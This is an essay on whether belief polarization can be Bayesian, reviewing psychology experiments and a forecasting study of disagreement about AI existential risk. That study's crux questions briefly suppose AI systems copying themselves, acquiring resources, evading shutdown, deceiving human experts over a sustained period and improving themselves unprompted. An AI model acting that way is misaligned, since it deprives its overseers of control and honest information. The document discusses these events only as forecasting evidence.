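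Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking people beforehand how probable each finding would be if the claim were true and if it were false. They can also invent a problem and supply those probabilities, choose evidence that has the same likelihood ratio for everyone, or randomly assign people to read opposite findings. If one group becomes more confident in deterrence after reading a study that supports it, and a similar group becomes more confident after reading a study that contradicts it, background beliefs cannot justify both increases. By the martingale property, a standard Bayesian cannot expect to become more confident whichever result she reads, unless she thought some third result was possible.

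In Plous's study, a safely contained breakdown made both supporters and opponents of nuclear power surer of their views. Supporters concentrated on the safeguards, which had worked, and opponents on the breakdown. A supporter might think a contained breakdown has a 50% chance of happening within ten years at a safe plant but only a 20% chance at an unsafe one, where a breakdown would probably turn into a disaster. An opponent might put the chances at 10% and 40%. The reported breakdown is then 2.5 times as likely at a safe plant by the supporter's estimates, and four times as likely at an unsafe plant by the opponent's, so both should move as Plous's participants did. But the participants did not give such estimates before reading about the accident, so their answers cannot show whether they were following estimates they already held or making them up afterwards to suit their conclusions,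 which would be a sign of bias.

### The diagnosis experiment

Jern and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by inventing a case nobody had prior opinions about. They recruited 417 people online and told them about a patient with one of four fictional diseases. Two of the diseases belonged to the "allozedic" class and two to the "hypozedic" class, and treatment depended only on the class. A chart showed how many of 1,000 earlier patients with the same symptoms had each disease. Participants said which class was more likely and how sure they were. They then saw two contradictory test results and answered again.

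In one version of the problem, a test indicates the correct disease 70% of the time and each of the other three diseases 10% of the time. One test result indicates allozedic disease 1, and the other indicates hypozedic disease 1.

| Disease | Earlier patients | Probability of these two results | Patients expected to get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allozedic 1 | 50 | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| Allozedic 2 | 300 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
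| Hypozedic 1 | 400 | 0.07 | 28.0 |
| Hypozedic 2 | 250 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

Before the tests, the chance of a hypozedic disease is 65%. Afterwards it is 82% (30.5 out of 37), because allozedic disease 1 is rare and the test that indicated it was probably wrong. If a doctor's chart had the two classes swapped, that doctor's estimate would fall from 35% to 18%. If the results had indicated the second disease in each class instead, both doctors' estimates would have moved to 50%.

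Jern and colleagues used more lopsided charts than this one to make the effect stronger. Everyone saw a chart of the same shape, but the class it favoured was random. In the polarization condition, participants should have become surer of their first answer, and people with opposite charts should have moved apart. In the moderation condition, participants should have become less sure. In the control condition, the tests named only the class of disease, so the results cancelled out and nobody should have moved. Before giving their second answer, some participants also had to say which of the two results was more likely to be accurate.

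| Condition | What Bayes' rule requires | Commonest response, with the forced choice | Commonest response, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | Surer | Surer (43%) | Less sure (40%) |
| Moderation | Less sure | Less sure (63%) | Less sure (52%) |
| Control | No change | No change and less sure (39% each) | No change (42%) |

The test results affected people's confidence. With the forced choice, 43% of people became surer in the polarization condition, compared with 22% in the control condition. One of the two tests always agreed with a person's first opinion, so people who always look for support for that opinion could have found it in all three conditions. People who always retreat when evidence conflicts could also have retreated in all three. The shares moved in the predicted direction in all four comparisons with the control condition, with p-values from 0.010 to 0.031. However,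 the statistical tests were one-tailed, and two-tailed tests would have put one of the four p-values above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The result supports the theory less well as a description of individuals. Even with the forced choice, most people in the polarization condition did not become surer, and without it the most common response was to become less sure. Jern and colleagues describe the support for their account as "qualified", which seems right. The experiment shows that at least some people diverge when they should under Bayes' rule, in a case where they have no reason to prefer one answer. It does not show whether the students in the death-penalty study reasoned this way, because those students were not given a chart.

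### A repeat, with something at stake

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the diagnosis experiment with 314 American adults, all of whom had to make the forced choice. The shares were close to the original ones. In the polarization condition, 44.8% became surer, against 30.5% in the control condition. In the moderation condition, 52.7% became less sure, against 27.6%.

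They also measured how far people's certainty moved on a scale from −100 to 100. People in the moderation condition lost about 32 more points than those in the control condition. People in the polarization condition gained only about 2 more points than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of them became surer, but the group as a whole did not become detectably more certain.

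Part of the explanation may be that participants were overconfident to begin with, starting at an average probability of 72% when the chart justified 65%. But Gelpí and colleagues took each model's starting point from the participants' own first answers, and the ideal Bayesian model still predicted more polarization than participants showed. The best-fitting models represented people who can keep only two possibilities in mind at a time. Someone considering only two of the four diseases may miss the comparison that makes one test result look like an error. In simulations, such reasoners were on average more cautious than the ideal Bayesian, and they polarized less and moderated less.

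Contrary to a common assumption, mental shortcuts can reduce polarization. Singer and colleagues' forgetful agents polarized because of their limitations, but in the diagnosis problem limited reasoning keeps people closer together than perfect reasoning would. So a lack of polarization is not always a sign of good reasoning.

In a second experiment, with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues presented the same kind of problem as a question about what was acidifying a lake or the soil, damaging crops or spreading a disease in the participant's home state. They gave half the participants a reason to prefer one of the two answers by telling them that the other would increase their tax burden by 5%. These participants rated the problem as more relevant to them, but the possible tax increase had no significant effect on how they responded to the test results. The best-fitting model again had two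 possibilities and no motivated reasoning.

This is rather weak evidence that motives don't matter, because the tax was imaginary. An unplanned analysis even found that, among people facing the cost, those who thought the problem more relevant to them moved towards the expensive answer.

A different result may be more relevant to real disputes. Liberals and moderates gave a higher initial probability to human activity as the cause of acid lakes and soil, whichever cause the chart favoured, while conservatives showed no such difference. Participants had apparently added their own beliefs about the environment to those the experimenters supplied, so even assigning priors may not fully control what people believe. If people do this with an invented problem and a chart in front of them, they almost certainly do it when they read about the death penalty or nuclear power.

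### Climate consensus in the United States and Australia

Another approach is to study a real dispute and infer from people's answers the background beliefs that would explain them. In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), Cook and Lewandowsky did this for climate change. They surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians in 2013 and told a random half of each group that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. They also measured trust in climate scientists and support for free markets, which they used as an indicator of political outlook.

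The message raised people's estimates of the level of agreement among scientists, which averaged 57% among those who had not seen it and 91% among those who had. In Australia, it also narrowed disagreement about human-caused warming, because it increased acceptance more among supporters of free markets than among opponents. Among Americans with the strongest support for free markets, however, those who saw the message accepted human-caused warming less than those who did not.

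This American result is fragile. It comes from a small part of a modest sample, and the test of whether political outlook changed the message's effect differently in the two countries gave a p-value of 0.06 for acceptance of human-caused warming and 0.04 for a related measure, the share of warming and other trends that people attributed to human activity. An earlier study by van der Linden and colleagues found that a similar message narrowed the political gap in the United States. Cook and Lewandowsky also compared people who received the message with others who did not, so they did not observe any individual becoming more sceptical.

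They then fitted a Bayesian network to the answers in each country. In the network, political outlook affects both trust in climate scientists and belief in human-caused warming, and these two together determine how probable it is that scientists agree. Because outlook can affect the evidence through trust, without passing through the claim about warming, the network allows contrary updating. The fitted American probabilities imply the following for someone at the free-market end of the scale:

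| Case | Probability before the message | Probability of a consensus | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are not the cause, scientists not trusted | 0.596 | 0.838 | 0.500 |
| Humans are the cause, scientists not trusted | 0.128 | 0.043 | 0.006 |
| Humans are not the cause, scientists trusted | 0.227 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Humans are the cause, scientists trusted | 0.049 | 0.765 | 0.037 |

This person starts at 18% for human-caused warming and ends at 8%. Few respondents were this extreme, so the example goes somewhat beyond the data, but it shows how the network produces the drop. Cook and Lewandowsky interpret the high probability of a consensus in the first row, 0.84, as an expectation that climate scientists would collude, or fall into groupthink, and agree on something false. In Australia the same figure was only 0.48.

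But the second row is just as important. Someone who thinks that scientists collude would presumably expect them to agree on human-caused warming whether or not it was real. If the second row also had a probability of 0.838, the message would raise this person's belief from 18% to 22%. Distrust alone is a reason to ignore a consensus rather than move away from it. The drop occurs because, in the fitted network, untrustworthy scientists are about nineteen times as likely to agree on human-caused warming when it is false as when it is true. The combination of distrust and human-caused warming accounts for most of this person's initial 18%, although Cook and Lewandowsky did not expect it to matter much because they thought it was rare.

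It is hard to believe that many free-market supporters thought this. Cook and Lewandowsky did not ask them, but chose the network's eight probabilities to make its output match the survey. The fit shows that some Bayesian could have given roughly the answers that Americans gave, but so could someone who disliked the message and reacted against it. A better test would be to ask people, before they see the message, how likely scientists would be to agree that humans are causing warming if it were true, and how likely if it were false. If strong free-market supporters said that agreement was far more likely if it were false, the Bayesian explanation would be much more convincing.

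### How often people move apart

Most of the larger experiments suggest that people seldom move apart after seeing the same evidence, which makes all of this less important. Kuhn and Lao had already found in 1996 that polarization after mixed evidence was infrequent. Jern and colleagues also describe several studies similar to the death-penalty study that had inconsistent results. In one, people who did not drink coffee became more convinced that coffee causes a disease after reading two conflicting studies, but heavy coffee drinkers did not change their view. In another, people's general attitudes to homosexuality moved apart, but their beliefs about homosexual people's behaviour did not.

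In two more of these studies, one about the Kennedy assassination and one covering eight political issues, only people with strong initial views diverged. Jern and colleagues say that their networks cannot explain this, but the networks may be able to. In their network about the strength of deterrence, a reader who gives the four strengths probabilities of 20%, 25%, 30% and 25% is only 55% confident that the death penalty deters. Reading one study that reports a very weak effect and one that reports a very strong effect would change her confidence by less than half a percentage point. No experimenter would notice such a small change, so it could look as though only people with strong views had moved.

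In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) ran three large experiments to find out how often people's opinions move in the opposite direction to the evidence, which is called backlash. They surveyed participants' opinions, later gave them randomly assigned information to read, and then surveyed them again. Random assignment made the groups similar, so any difference between them afterward could be attributed to what they had read. Unlike the students in the 1979 study, participants did not have to estimate how far their own opinions had moved.

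The first experiment, in June 2016, tested views on gun control in a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. A mass shooting in Orlando had happened shortly before, so opinions might have been especially rigid. Some participants saw graphs from an invented academic article suggesting that gun laws reduce deaths and assaults, and others saw graphs suggesting the opposite. Views on specific policies hardly changed. But among people who had favoured stricter laws, the graphs against gun control reduced support for them by about 7 percentage points, so the unwelcome evidence shifted views in the direction it supported.

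The second experiment used videos for and against raising the minimum wage. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives the number of participants as 1,169, correcting the published article's figure of 1,170. Compared with people who saw one video from each side, supporters of an increase who saw two videos against it lowered the minimum wage they wanted by $1.70 an hour. Opponents who saw two videos in favour raised theirs by about $0.60, although this effect was only marginally significant.

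The third experiment adapted the death-penalty materials, which Kuhn and Lao had passed on. Instead of giving everyone one study on each side, Guess and Coppock gave 686 people different pairs of studies, some supporting deterrence, some contradicting it and some inconclusive. These are the estimated effects of each additional study on belief in deterrence, measured on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Each additional study | Supporters | Opponents |
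|---|---|---|
| In favour of deterrence | +0.12 | +0.31 |
| Against deterrence | −0.36 | −0.20 |

Both groups moved in the direction of the evidence, and each moved further when the evidence was unwelcome, the opposite of what one would expect from people protecting their opinions. This may be partly because supporters were already near the top of the scale and opponents near the bottom, leaving them little room to become more extreme. Changing the evidence from two studies against deterrence to two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point in both groups. It raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters but, after the later corrections, by only 0.23 among opponents. The effect on opponents' support may have been smaller because many of them object to the death penalty for reasons other than deterrence.

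One of Guess and Coppock's groups read one study on each side. Both supporters and opponents in this group believed slightly more in deterrence, by about 0.3 points, than people who read two inconclusive studies, although the difference was significant only among opponents. There was no sign that the mixed evidence had moved their views further apart.

Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects on supporters and opponents were in the direction the information supported, and the other was close to zero. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2018) reports a similar result for factual corrections. An earlier experiment had found that conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading that there were none. Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that strengthened the false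 belief.

Some people could still have moved the wrong way, even though the averages don't show it. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their method can prove that backlash occurs but cannot rule it out, because nobody can observe what the same person would have believed after reading something else. They suggest that backlash might appear in more hostile settings, where opponents routinely insult each other.

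Parallel updating does not show that people are unbiased either. Suppose someone who is 20% confident in deterrence reads a study with a likelihood ratio of 4. She should move to 50%. If dislike of the conclusion leads her to treat the ratio as 2, she moves to 33%, still in the right direction. To detect this kind of bias, an experimenter has to know how far she should have moved.

The rarity of contrary updating isn't a strong argument against the Bayesian models either. These models mostly predict parallel updating when evidence points one way, as it did for most of Guess and Coppock's participants. Even in the random networks that Jern and colleagues chose because they allow contrary updating, people diverged in at most 12% of trials. The large experiments weaken the case for treating the 1979 result as typical of how people respond to evidence, whether or not the students were rational.

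### Bias that priors do not explain

Researchers often test for motivated reasoning by giving people the same study with different conclusions and asking how good it is. People usually rate it more highly when they like the conclusion. In *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that this design is confounded, because changing the conclusion changes both how welcome the study is and how well it fits what the reader already believed. Even an unbiased reader should take that fit into account.

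They make the same objection to experiments that attribute one claim to different political parties. A Democrat may accept a claim from a Democratic politician more readily out of loyalty, or because she thinks Democratic politicians are more often right. The experiment shows that the party label matters, but not why. Measuring the reader's initial belief about the claim helps with the first design, but the second would also require measuring any beliefs she has about how reliable each party is.

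Evidence about legal decisions has a similar weakness. In an experiment by Holyoak and Simon, participants acted as judges in a case about an investor who had posted a damaging message about a company online. Those who had read that the investor was honest tended to accept his side's position on all six disputed issues, including whether an online message is more like a newspaper article or a telephone call. Those who had read that he was dishonest tended to reject all six. Participants seem to have adjusted every judgement to fit their verdict. Jern and colleagues reply that a dishonest person's statements are more likely to be false, so learning that the investor is dishonest should cast some doubt on everything he says. This is convincing for his account of his motives, but less so for the comparison with newspapers and telephone calls, which participants could judge for themselves.

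In some related experiments, the order of the information affected people's conclusions. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that their account cannot produce such effects, since a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion in any order. Experimenters can therefore use order to test for departures from Bayesian reasoning without knowing anyone's priors. But people may show order effects even if they don't want to reach a particular conclusion. If they can consider only a few possibilities at once, their conclusions may depend on which ones came up first.

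The economist Michael Thaler tested for motives more directly in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked people factual questions on politically charged subjects and had them give their median guess, one they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher than their guess, or a message that it was lower. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or never did, and participants estimated how likely the source was to be truthful.

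Let $s$ be a participant's initial probability that the source is truthful. By her own account, a truthful source had a 50% chance of saying "higher", and so did a lying one. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{truthful}\mid\text{"higher"})=\frac{0.5\,s}{0.5\,s+0.5\,(1-s)}=s$$

The message should therefore not change her opinion of the source, however extreme her beliefs about the subject are. Whether she thinks crime is very high or very low, the message disagrees with her own guess, and she should consider it equally likely to be true or false. Thaler nevertheless found that people trusted a message more when it favoured their party's side, on subjects including immigration, crime, racial discrimination, climate change and gun laws.

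The argument depends on people's guesses being true medians. Suppose a participant guesses 40 but thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is higher. If she gives the source a 50% chance of being truthful, the message "higher" should raise that to 60%. Partisans who moderated their guesses to seem reasonable would therefore look biased even if they were not. But to explain the results, they would have to do this in a consistent direction on many topics. The design also removes the main confound in the earlier studies, that people find welcome conclusions more plausible to begin with.

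Thaler's result is the best evidence here that some people's wishes affect their beliefs. It is consistent with the finding that people usually update in the direction of the evidence, because a motive can affect how much they trust a source without reversing how they interpret its message. A small bias of this kind could also have large effects later. Hana's and Ivo's beliefs about the river diverged because they trusted different laboratories. If a wish to blame or excuse the factory had caused that difference in trust, every later update would still follow Bayes' rule, and an experimenter who tested only those updates would not detect the bias.

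## How well evidence about AI discriminates between high and low risk

In most experiments on real disputes, researchers don't ask participants beforehand how they would interpret a finding. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did ask, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, they asked 22 forecasters how likely various events were, mostly by 2030, and how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if each event happened. The likelihood ratios calculated from these answers are mostly close to 1 for individual forecasters.

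Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and generalists in a 2022 forecasting tournament discussed existential risks for four months without materially changing each other's views.

### Eight weeks of argument

The study defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million or world economic output stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

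Eleven of the participants were sceptics who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters (generalists with proven records of predicting events) and two were specialists. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested the first candidates for this group. Because the organizers chose the two groups for their disagreement, the gap between them does not measure how far experts in general disagree.

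The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other camp in which they tried to summarize each other's views. These were their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100:

| | Sceptics, median | Sceptics, range | Concerned, median | Concerned, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
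| After | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error.

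Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem, because at the end each camp could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its study noticed that the sceptics' summary of the other side left out the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own leading argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. If extinction requires four independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 6%, but if survival requires four such steps, the risk is 94%. People who frame the problem in these two ways can start far apart even if they agree about how uncertain each step is.

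### What the gap in priors explains

The camps could have kept disagreeing because the evidence was weak, because their priors were so different, or because they interpreted the evidence differently. Assuming that everyone interpreted the evidence the same way makes it easiest to see what the priors can explain.

A concerned participant at 20% has odds of 1 to 4 on catastrophe, and a sceptic at 0.12% has odds of about 1 to 832. The first odds are 208 times the second and, as with Clara and Dan, evidence whose meaning they agreed on would not change that. In percentage points, the two would move like this:

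| Shared likelihood ratio | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.4% | 0.012% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 1.5 | 27% | 0.18% | 27 |
| 10 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 100 | 96% | 11% | 85 |
| 830 | 99.5% | 50% | 50 |

If a piece of evidence is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, seeing it would lead the concerned participant to think catastrophe probable but raise the sceptic's estimate only to about 1%. To reach 50%, the sceptic would need evidence about 830 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. So a large gap in priors can keep two people on opposite sides of the question even after both have seen a lot of strong evidence.

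The sceptics' low prior does not explain why they moved so little during the study, because a low prior keeps a change small in percentage points but not in proportion. If the arguments had had a likelihood ratio of 10, the median sceptic's estimate would have risen from 0.10% to about 1%. It actually rose to 0.12%, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.2. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.75. These calculations treat each median as one person, which is only roughly right. Either the arguments seemed weak to the people hearing them, or those people had heard them before.

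Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary saw the sceptics' reaction as evidence against the arguments. In the commenter's view, long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that cannot persuade a group of smart people with good predictive records is probably wrong too. The commenter would have felt differently if the sceptics had raised their estimates to 1% or 2%, which would have taken a ratio of 10 or 20.

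This inference is weaker if the arguments were not new. The sceptics had already discussed AI in the tournament, and the organizers had asked them to prepare by reading essays that made the case for concern. Their opening forecasts may already have reflected most of the weight they gave these arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues also say that discussion alone gave the participants little new evidence about what will happen with AI.

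### Measuring how much an answer would matter

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be settled before the main dispute and whose answers would change their view of it. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions and compared them using two measures.

Let $u$ be a person's present probability of catastrophe and $c$ her probability that the answer to a crux will be "yes". Let $u_1$ be her probability of catastrophe given a "yes", and $u_0$ her probability given a "no". The organizers asked for the first three numbers and worked out $u_0$ from the martingale property:

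$$u=c\,u_1+(1-c)\,u_0$$

Value of information measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. It can be written as the expected fall in her uncertainty,

$$\text{VOI}=h(u)-\big[c\,h(u_1)+(1-c)\,h(u_0)\big]$$

where $h(x)=-x\log x-(1-x)\log(1-x)$, with logarithms to base 10. The function $h$ is zero for someone who is certain and largest for someone at 50%. The organizers used logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

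In one of their examples, a person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% thinks a crux has a 35% chance of resolving "yes". She would move to 28% after a "yes" and 15.7% after a "no", so the formula gives the crux a value of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth $h(0.2)$, or 0.217. The crux is therefore worth about 2% of the maximum, roughly as much as the concerned camp's leading cruxes.

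Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. It relies on the logarithmic score, which rates a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If two people hold probabilities $p$ and $q$, their disagreement is what each would gain on this score by adopting the other's probability if the other were right, added together:

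$$D(p,q)=(p-q)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

The value of discrimination is the expected fall in $D$. It is negative if the answer is expected to leave the two people further apart. They may disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so the organizers combined their forecasts using the geometric mean of their odds.

### The leading cruxes

Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants' question was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say their probability of catastrophe had halved. Its median value was 2.4% of the maximum. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and its value was 1.2% of the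 maximum.

The two lists did not otherwise overlap. The concerned participants also wanted to know about war between major powers, tests of dangerous capabilities and a theoretical solution to alignment. The sceptics wanted to know whether technology capable of killing everyone was on the way, whether an AI had swung an election, and whether developers had been forced to shut down a power-seeking system.

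Participants had better questions than these medians suggest. The median participant's own best question was worth 5% of the maximum in the concerned camp and 10% in the sceptical one. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the first figure with someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and would lower it to about 6% after a "yes", which implies a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 1 against catastrophe. In their sceptical example, the probability rises from 1% to 3.4%, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1 in favour.

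### The likelihood ratios behind the forecasts

Olga's and Pavel's beliefs before and after reading a study were enough to calculate their likelihood ratios. Conditional forecasts allow the same calculation before the evidence arrives. A person's likelihood ratio for an answer is her odds on catastrophe given that answer, divided by her present odds.

The organizers published some participants' forecasts under aliases. The last two columns of this table give the ratios that those forecasts imply, with C for a concerned participant and S for a sceptic.

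| Crux, by 2030 | Forecaster | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | If "yes" | If "no" | Ratio, "yes" | Ratio, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Yael (C) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 1.48 | 0.81 |
| The same | Blake (S) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| The same | Riley (C) | 55% | 30% | 35% | 23.9% | 1.26 | 0.73 |
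| The same | Flint (S) | 1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| An AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without being asked | Pascal (C) | 75% | 9% | 10% | 6% | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| The same | Ash (S) | 10% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.098% | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| A leading model shows it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | Zoe (C) | 10% | 21% | 18% | 21.3% | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| The same | Blake (S) | 10% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.198% | 1.10 | 0.99 |
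| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates | Riley (C) | 20% | 30% | 15% | 33.8% | 0.41 | 1.19 |

The forecasters treated these events as weak evidence, though some sound very alarming. Yael's answers imply that testers have a 42% chance of finding the three abilities if a catastrophe is coming and a 28% chance if it isn't. Blake's imply 16.5% and 15%. On Blake's figures, it would take about 65 independent findings of this strength to raise the probability of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 50%. If Blake gave each finding as much weight as Yael does, it would still take about 16.

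Weak ratios partly result from thinking an event fairly likely. Blake gave the testers' finding a 15% chance. Even if the finding were certain to come before any catastrophe, its ratio would be only about 6.7, because Blake would also expect it about 15% of the time without one. A ratio of 830, enough to move a sceptic from 0.12% to 50%, requires evidence with at most a 0.12% chance of appearing if no catastrophe were coming. The sceptic could not coherently expect to see such evidence, because by the martingale property she can give at most a 0.24% chance to ever reaching 50%.

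Some sceptics would have moved further than Blake and Flint. The median sceptical forecast was 1% if testers found the three abilities, compared with 0.1% without that information. This suggests a ratio of about 10, but the two medians may come from different people. The median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, so its expected effect on the forecast was small.

### How the best crux would narrow the gap

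The question about copying, resources and shutdown was the most useful for reducing disagreement. A "yes" requires METR (formerly ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a project with similar aims to conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. An incident in which an AI system escaped its operators' control would not settle the question by itself. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, one of two versions of this question was the most useful.

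Blake and Yael were the median pair, 22.7 percentage points apart. Both would become more worried after a "yes" and less worried after a "no". A "yes" would widen their gap to 30.3 points, because Yael would move much further, while a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. The question narrows their gap on average only because a "no" is more likely.

Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement, or 1.22 points. The percentage is correct for $D$, the logarithmic measure. In percentage points, the expected gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7, a reduction of about 1.0 point, or 4.5%. The reduction is about a twentieth on either measure.

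The expected narrowing of the gap between Yael and Blake depends on whose forecast of the crux one uses. The combined odds give a "yes" a 22% chance. With Yael's forecast of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, while with Blake's 15% it falls to 20.9. As in the results of Kartik and colleagues, Blake expects the evidence to bring Yael closer, while Yael expects almost no change in Blake. The expected narrowing therefore comes almost entirely from their disagreement about what testers will find by 2030. They mostly agree on what the finding would mean, and their gap in base-2 log-odds would change little, from 7.2 now to 7.6 after a "yes" or 6.9 after a "no".

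### Disagreement about what an answer would mean

On other questions, the forecasters interpreted the same answer differently. A demonstration of sustained deception would make Blake slightly more worried and Zoe slightly less. This is contrary updating, although it would bring their views closer together. Zoe's comment on the METR question suggests one reason, which is that she would find it somewhat reassuring if testers were good enough to catch such behaviour by 2030.

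Trust in sources had a larger effect. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, Riley's forecast would fall from 30% to 15%. The sceptic Claire's would stay at one in a billion, and six of the other eight sceptics who answered said theirs would not change either. This was the question most likely to increase disagreement, because the researchers probably won't change their minds, in which case Riley's forecast would rise to 33.8%.

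Participants in the same camp sometimes interpreted evidence differently. The organizers also asked about a year of worldwide economic growth above 15% by 2070. Six concerned participants would find this reassuring and five alarming. Among the sceptics, two would find it reassuring, five alarming and four irrelevant. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show how dangerous AI was becoming. Any correlation between these readings and the camps' initial views would tend to reduce polarization.

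Forecasters who seem to disagree about what an event would mean for AI risk may instead be picturing different events. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system holding off a government, while a sceptic may picture a contrived laboratory demonstration that fits the question's wording. They might react the same way to whichever event actually happened. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which better wording could reduce but not remove.

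All three explanations have some support, but they explain different things. Weak or familiar evidence best explains why people barely changed their views during the eight weeks, and weak cruxes explain why the organizers expected so little convergence by 2030. The gap in priors explains why the camps would stay far apart even after much stronger evidence. Disagreement about what the evidence means matters for some questions, especially those that depend on whom to trust.

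### How far to trust the forecasts

People may not know how they would react to evidence they haven't seen. The organizers twice asked participants to forecast the risk of catastrophe after two hypothetical incidents in which AI systems kill large and growing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median forecast was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, which was lower than their forecast without the incidents. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

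Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their forecasts little, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because policymakers were giving AI more attention. If people misjudge their own reactions this much, the difference between a ratio of 1.1 and one of 1.3 means very little, and even the direction of a small update is doubtful.

With only 22 participants, many of the rankings could also be due to chance. The published ratios are better evidence that these forecasters knew of no single question likely to settle their dispute than they are of how useful any one question is.

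### What track records can add

Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, and usually only a "yes" can come before the deadline. So someone like Yael should become slightly less worried each year that testers don't report the three abilities, and considerably more worried immediately if they do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. The 169-person tournament covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so the overall result does not show how the groups compared on AI progress. It also does not directly compare the two camps of 2023, because the organizers recruited the concerned camp separately.

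Equal accuracy gives neither group a reason to defer to the other. Some of the questions may also have been poor tests. Rosenberg and colleagues note that superforecasters and specialists in the tournament often made similar short-term forecasts about AI while disagreeing about extinction. Where their forecasts matched, no outcome could have favoured one group. Even if one group turns out to have predicted 2030 much better, it will still be unclear how far that accuracy extends to forecasts for 2100.

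### Where the camps were closer

The two camps disagreed less when the organizers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The figures are median probabilities that AI will cause at least one of them:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
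| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this time | 60% | 70% |

The concerned participants placed most of the danger in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the next thousand years. The median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

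The camps still disagreed when the question included disasters that some people would survive. The concerned participants gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%. The camps came closest on misuse, where the concerned participants gave a 2% chance, and the sceptics 4%, that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100.

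The totals for the next thousand years, 40% and 30%, are close, but this doesn't mean the dispute has nearly disappeared. The wider question includes outcomes from which humanity could recover, and nobody will be able to check the answer for centuries. The figures are more useful for showing what the sceptics' low forecast for 2100 depends on. Many of them gave a low forecast partly because they thought there was not enough time before then.

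### Why faster progress need not mean higher risk

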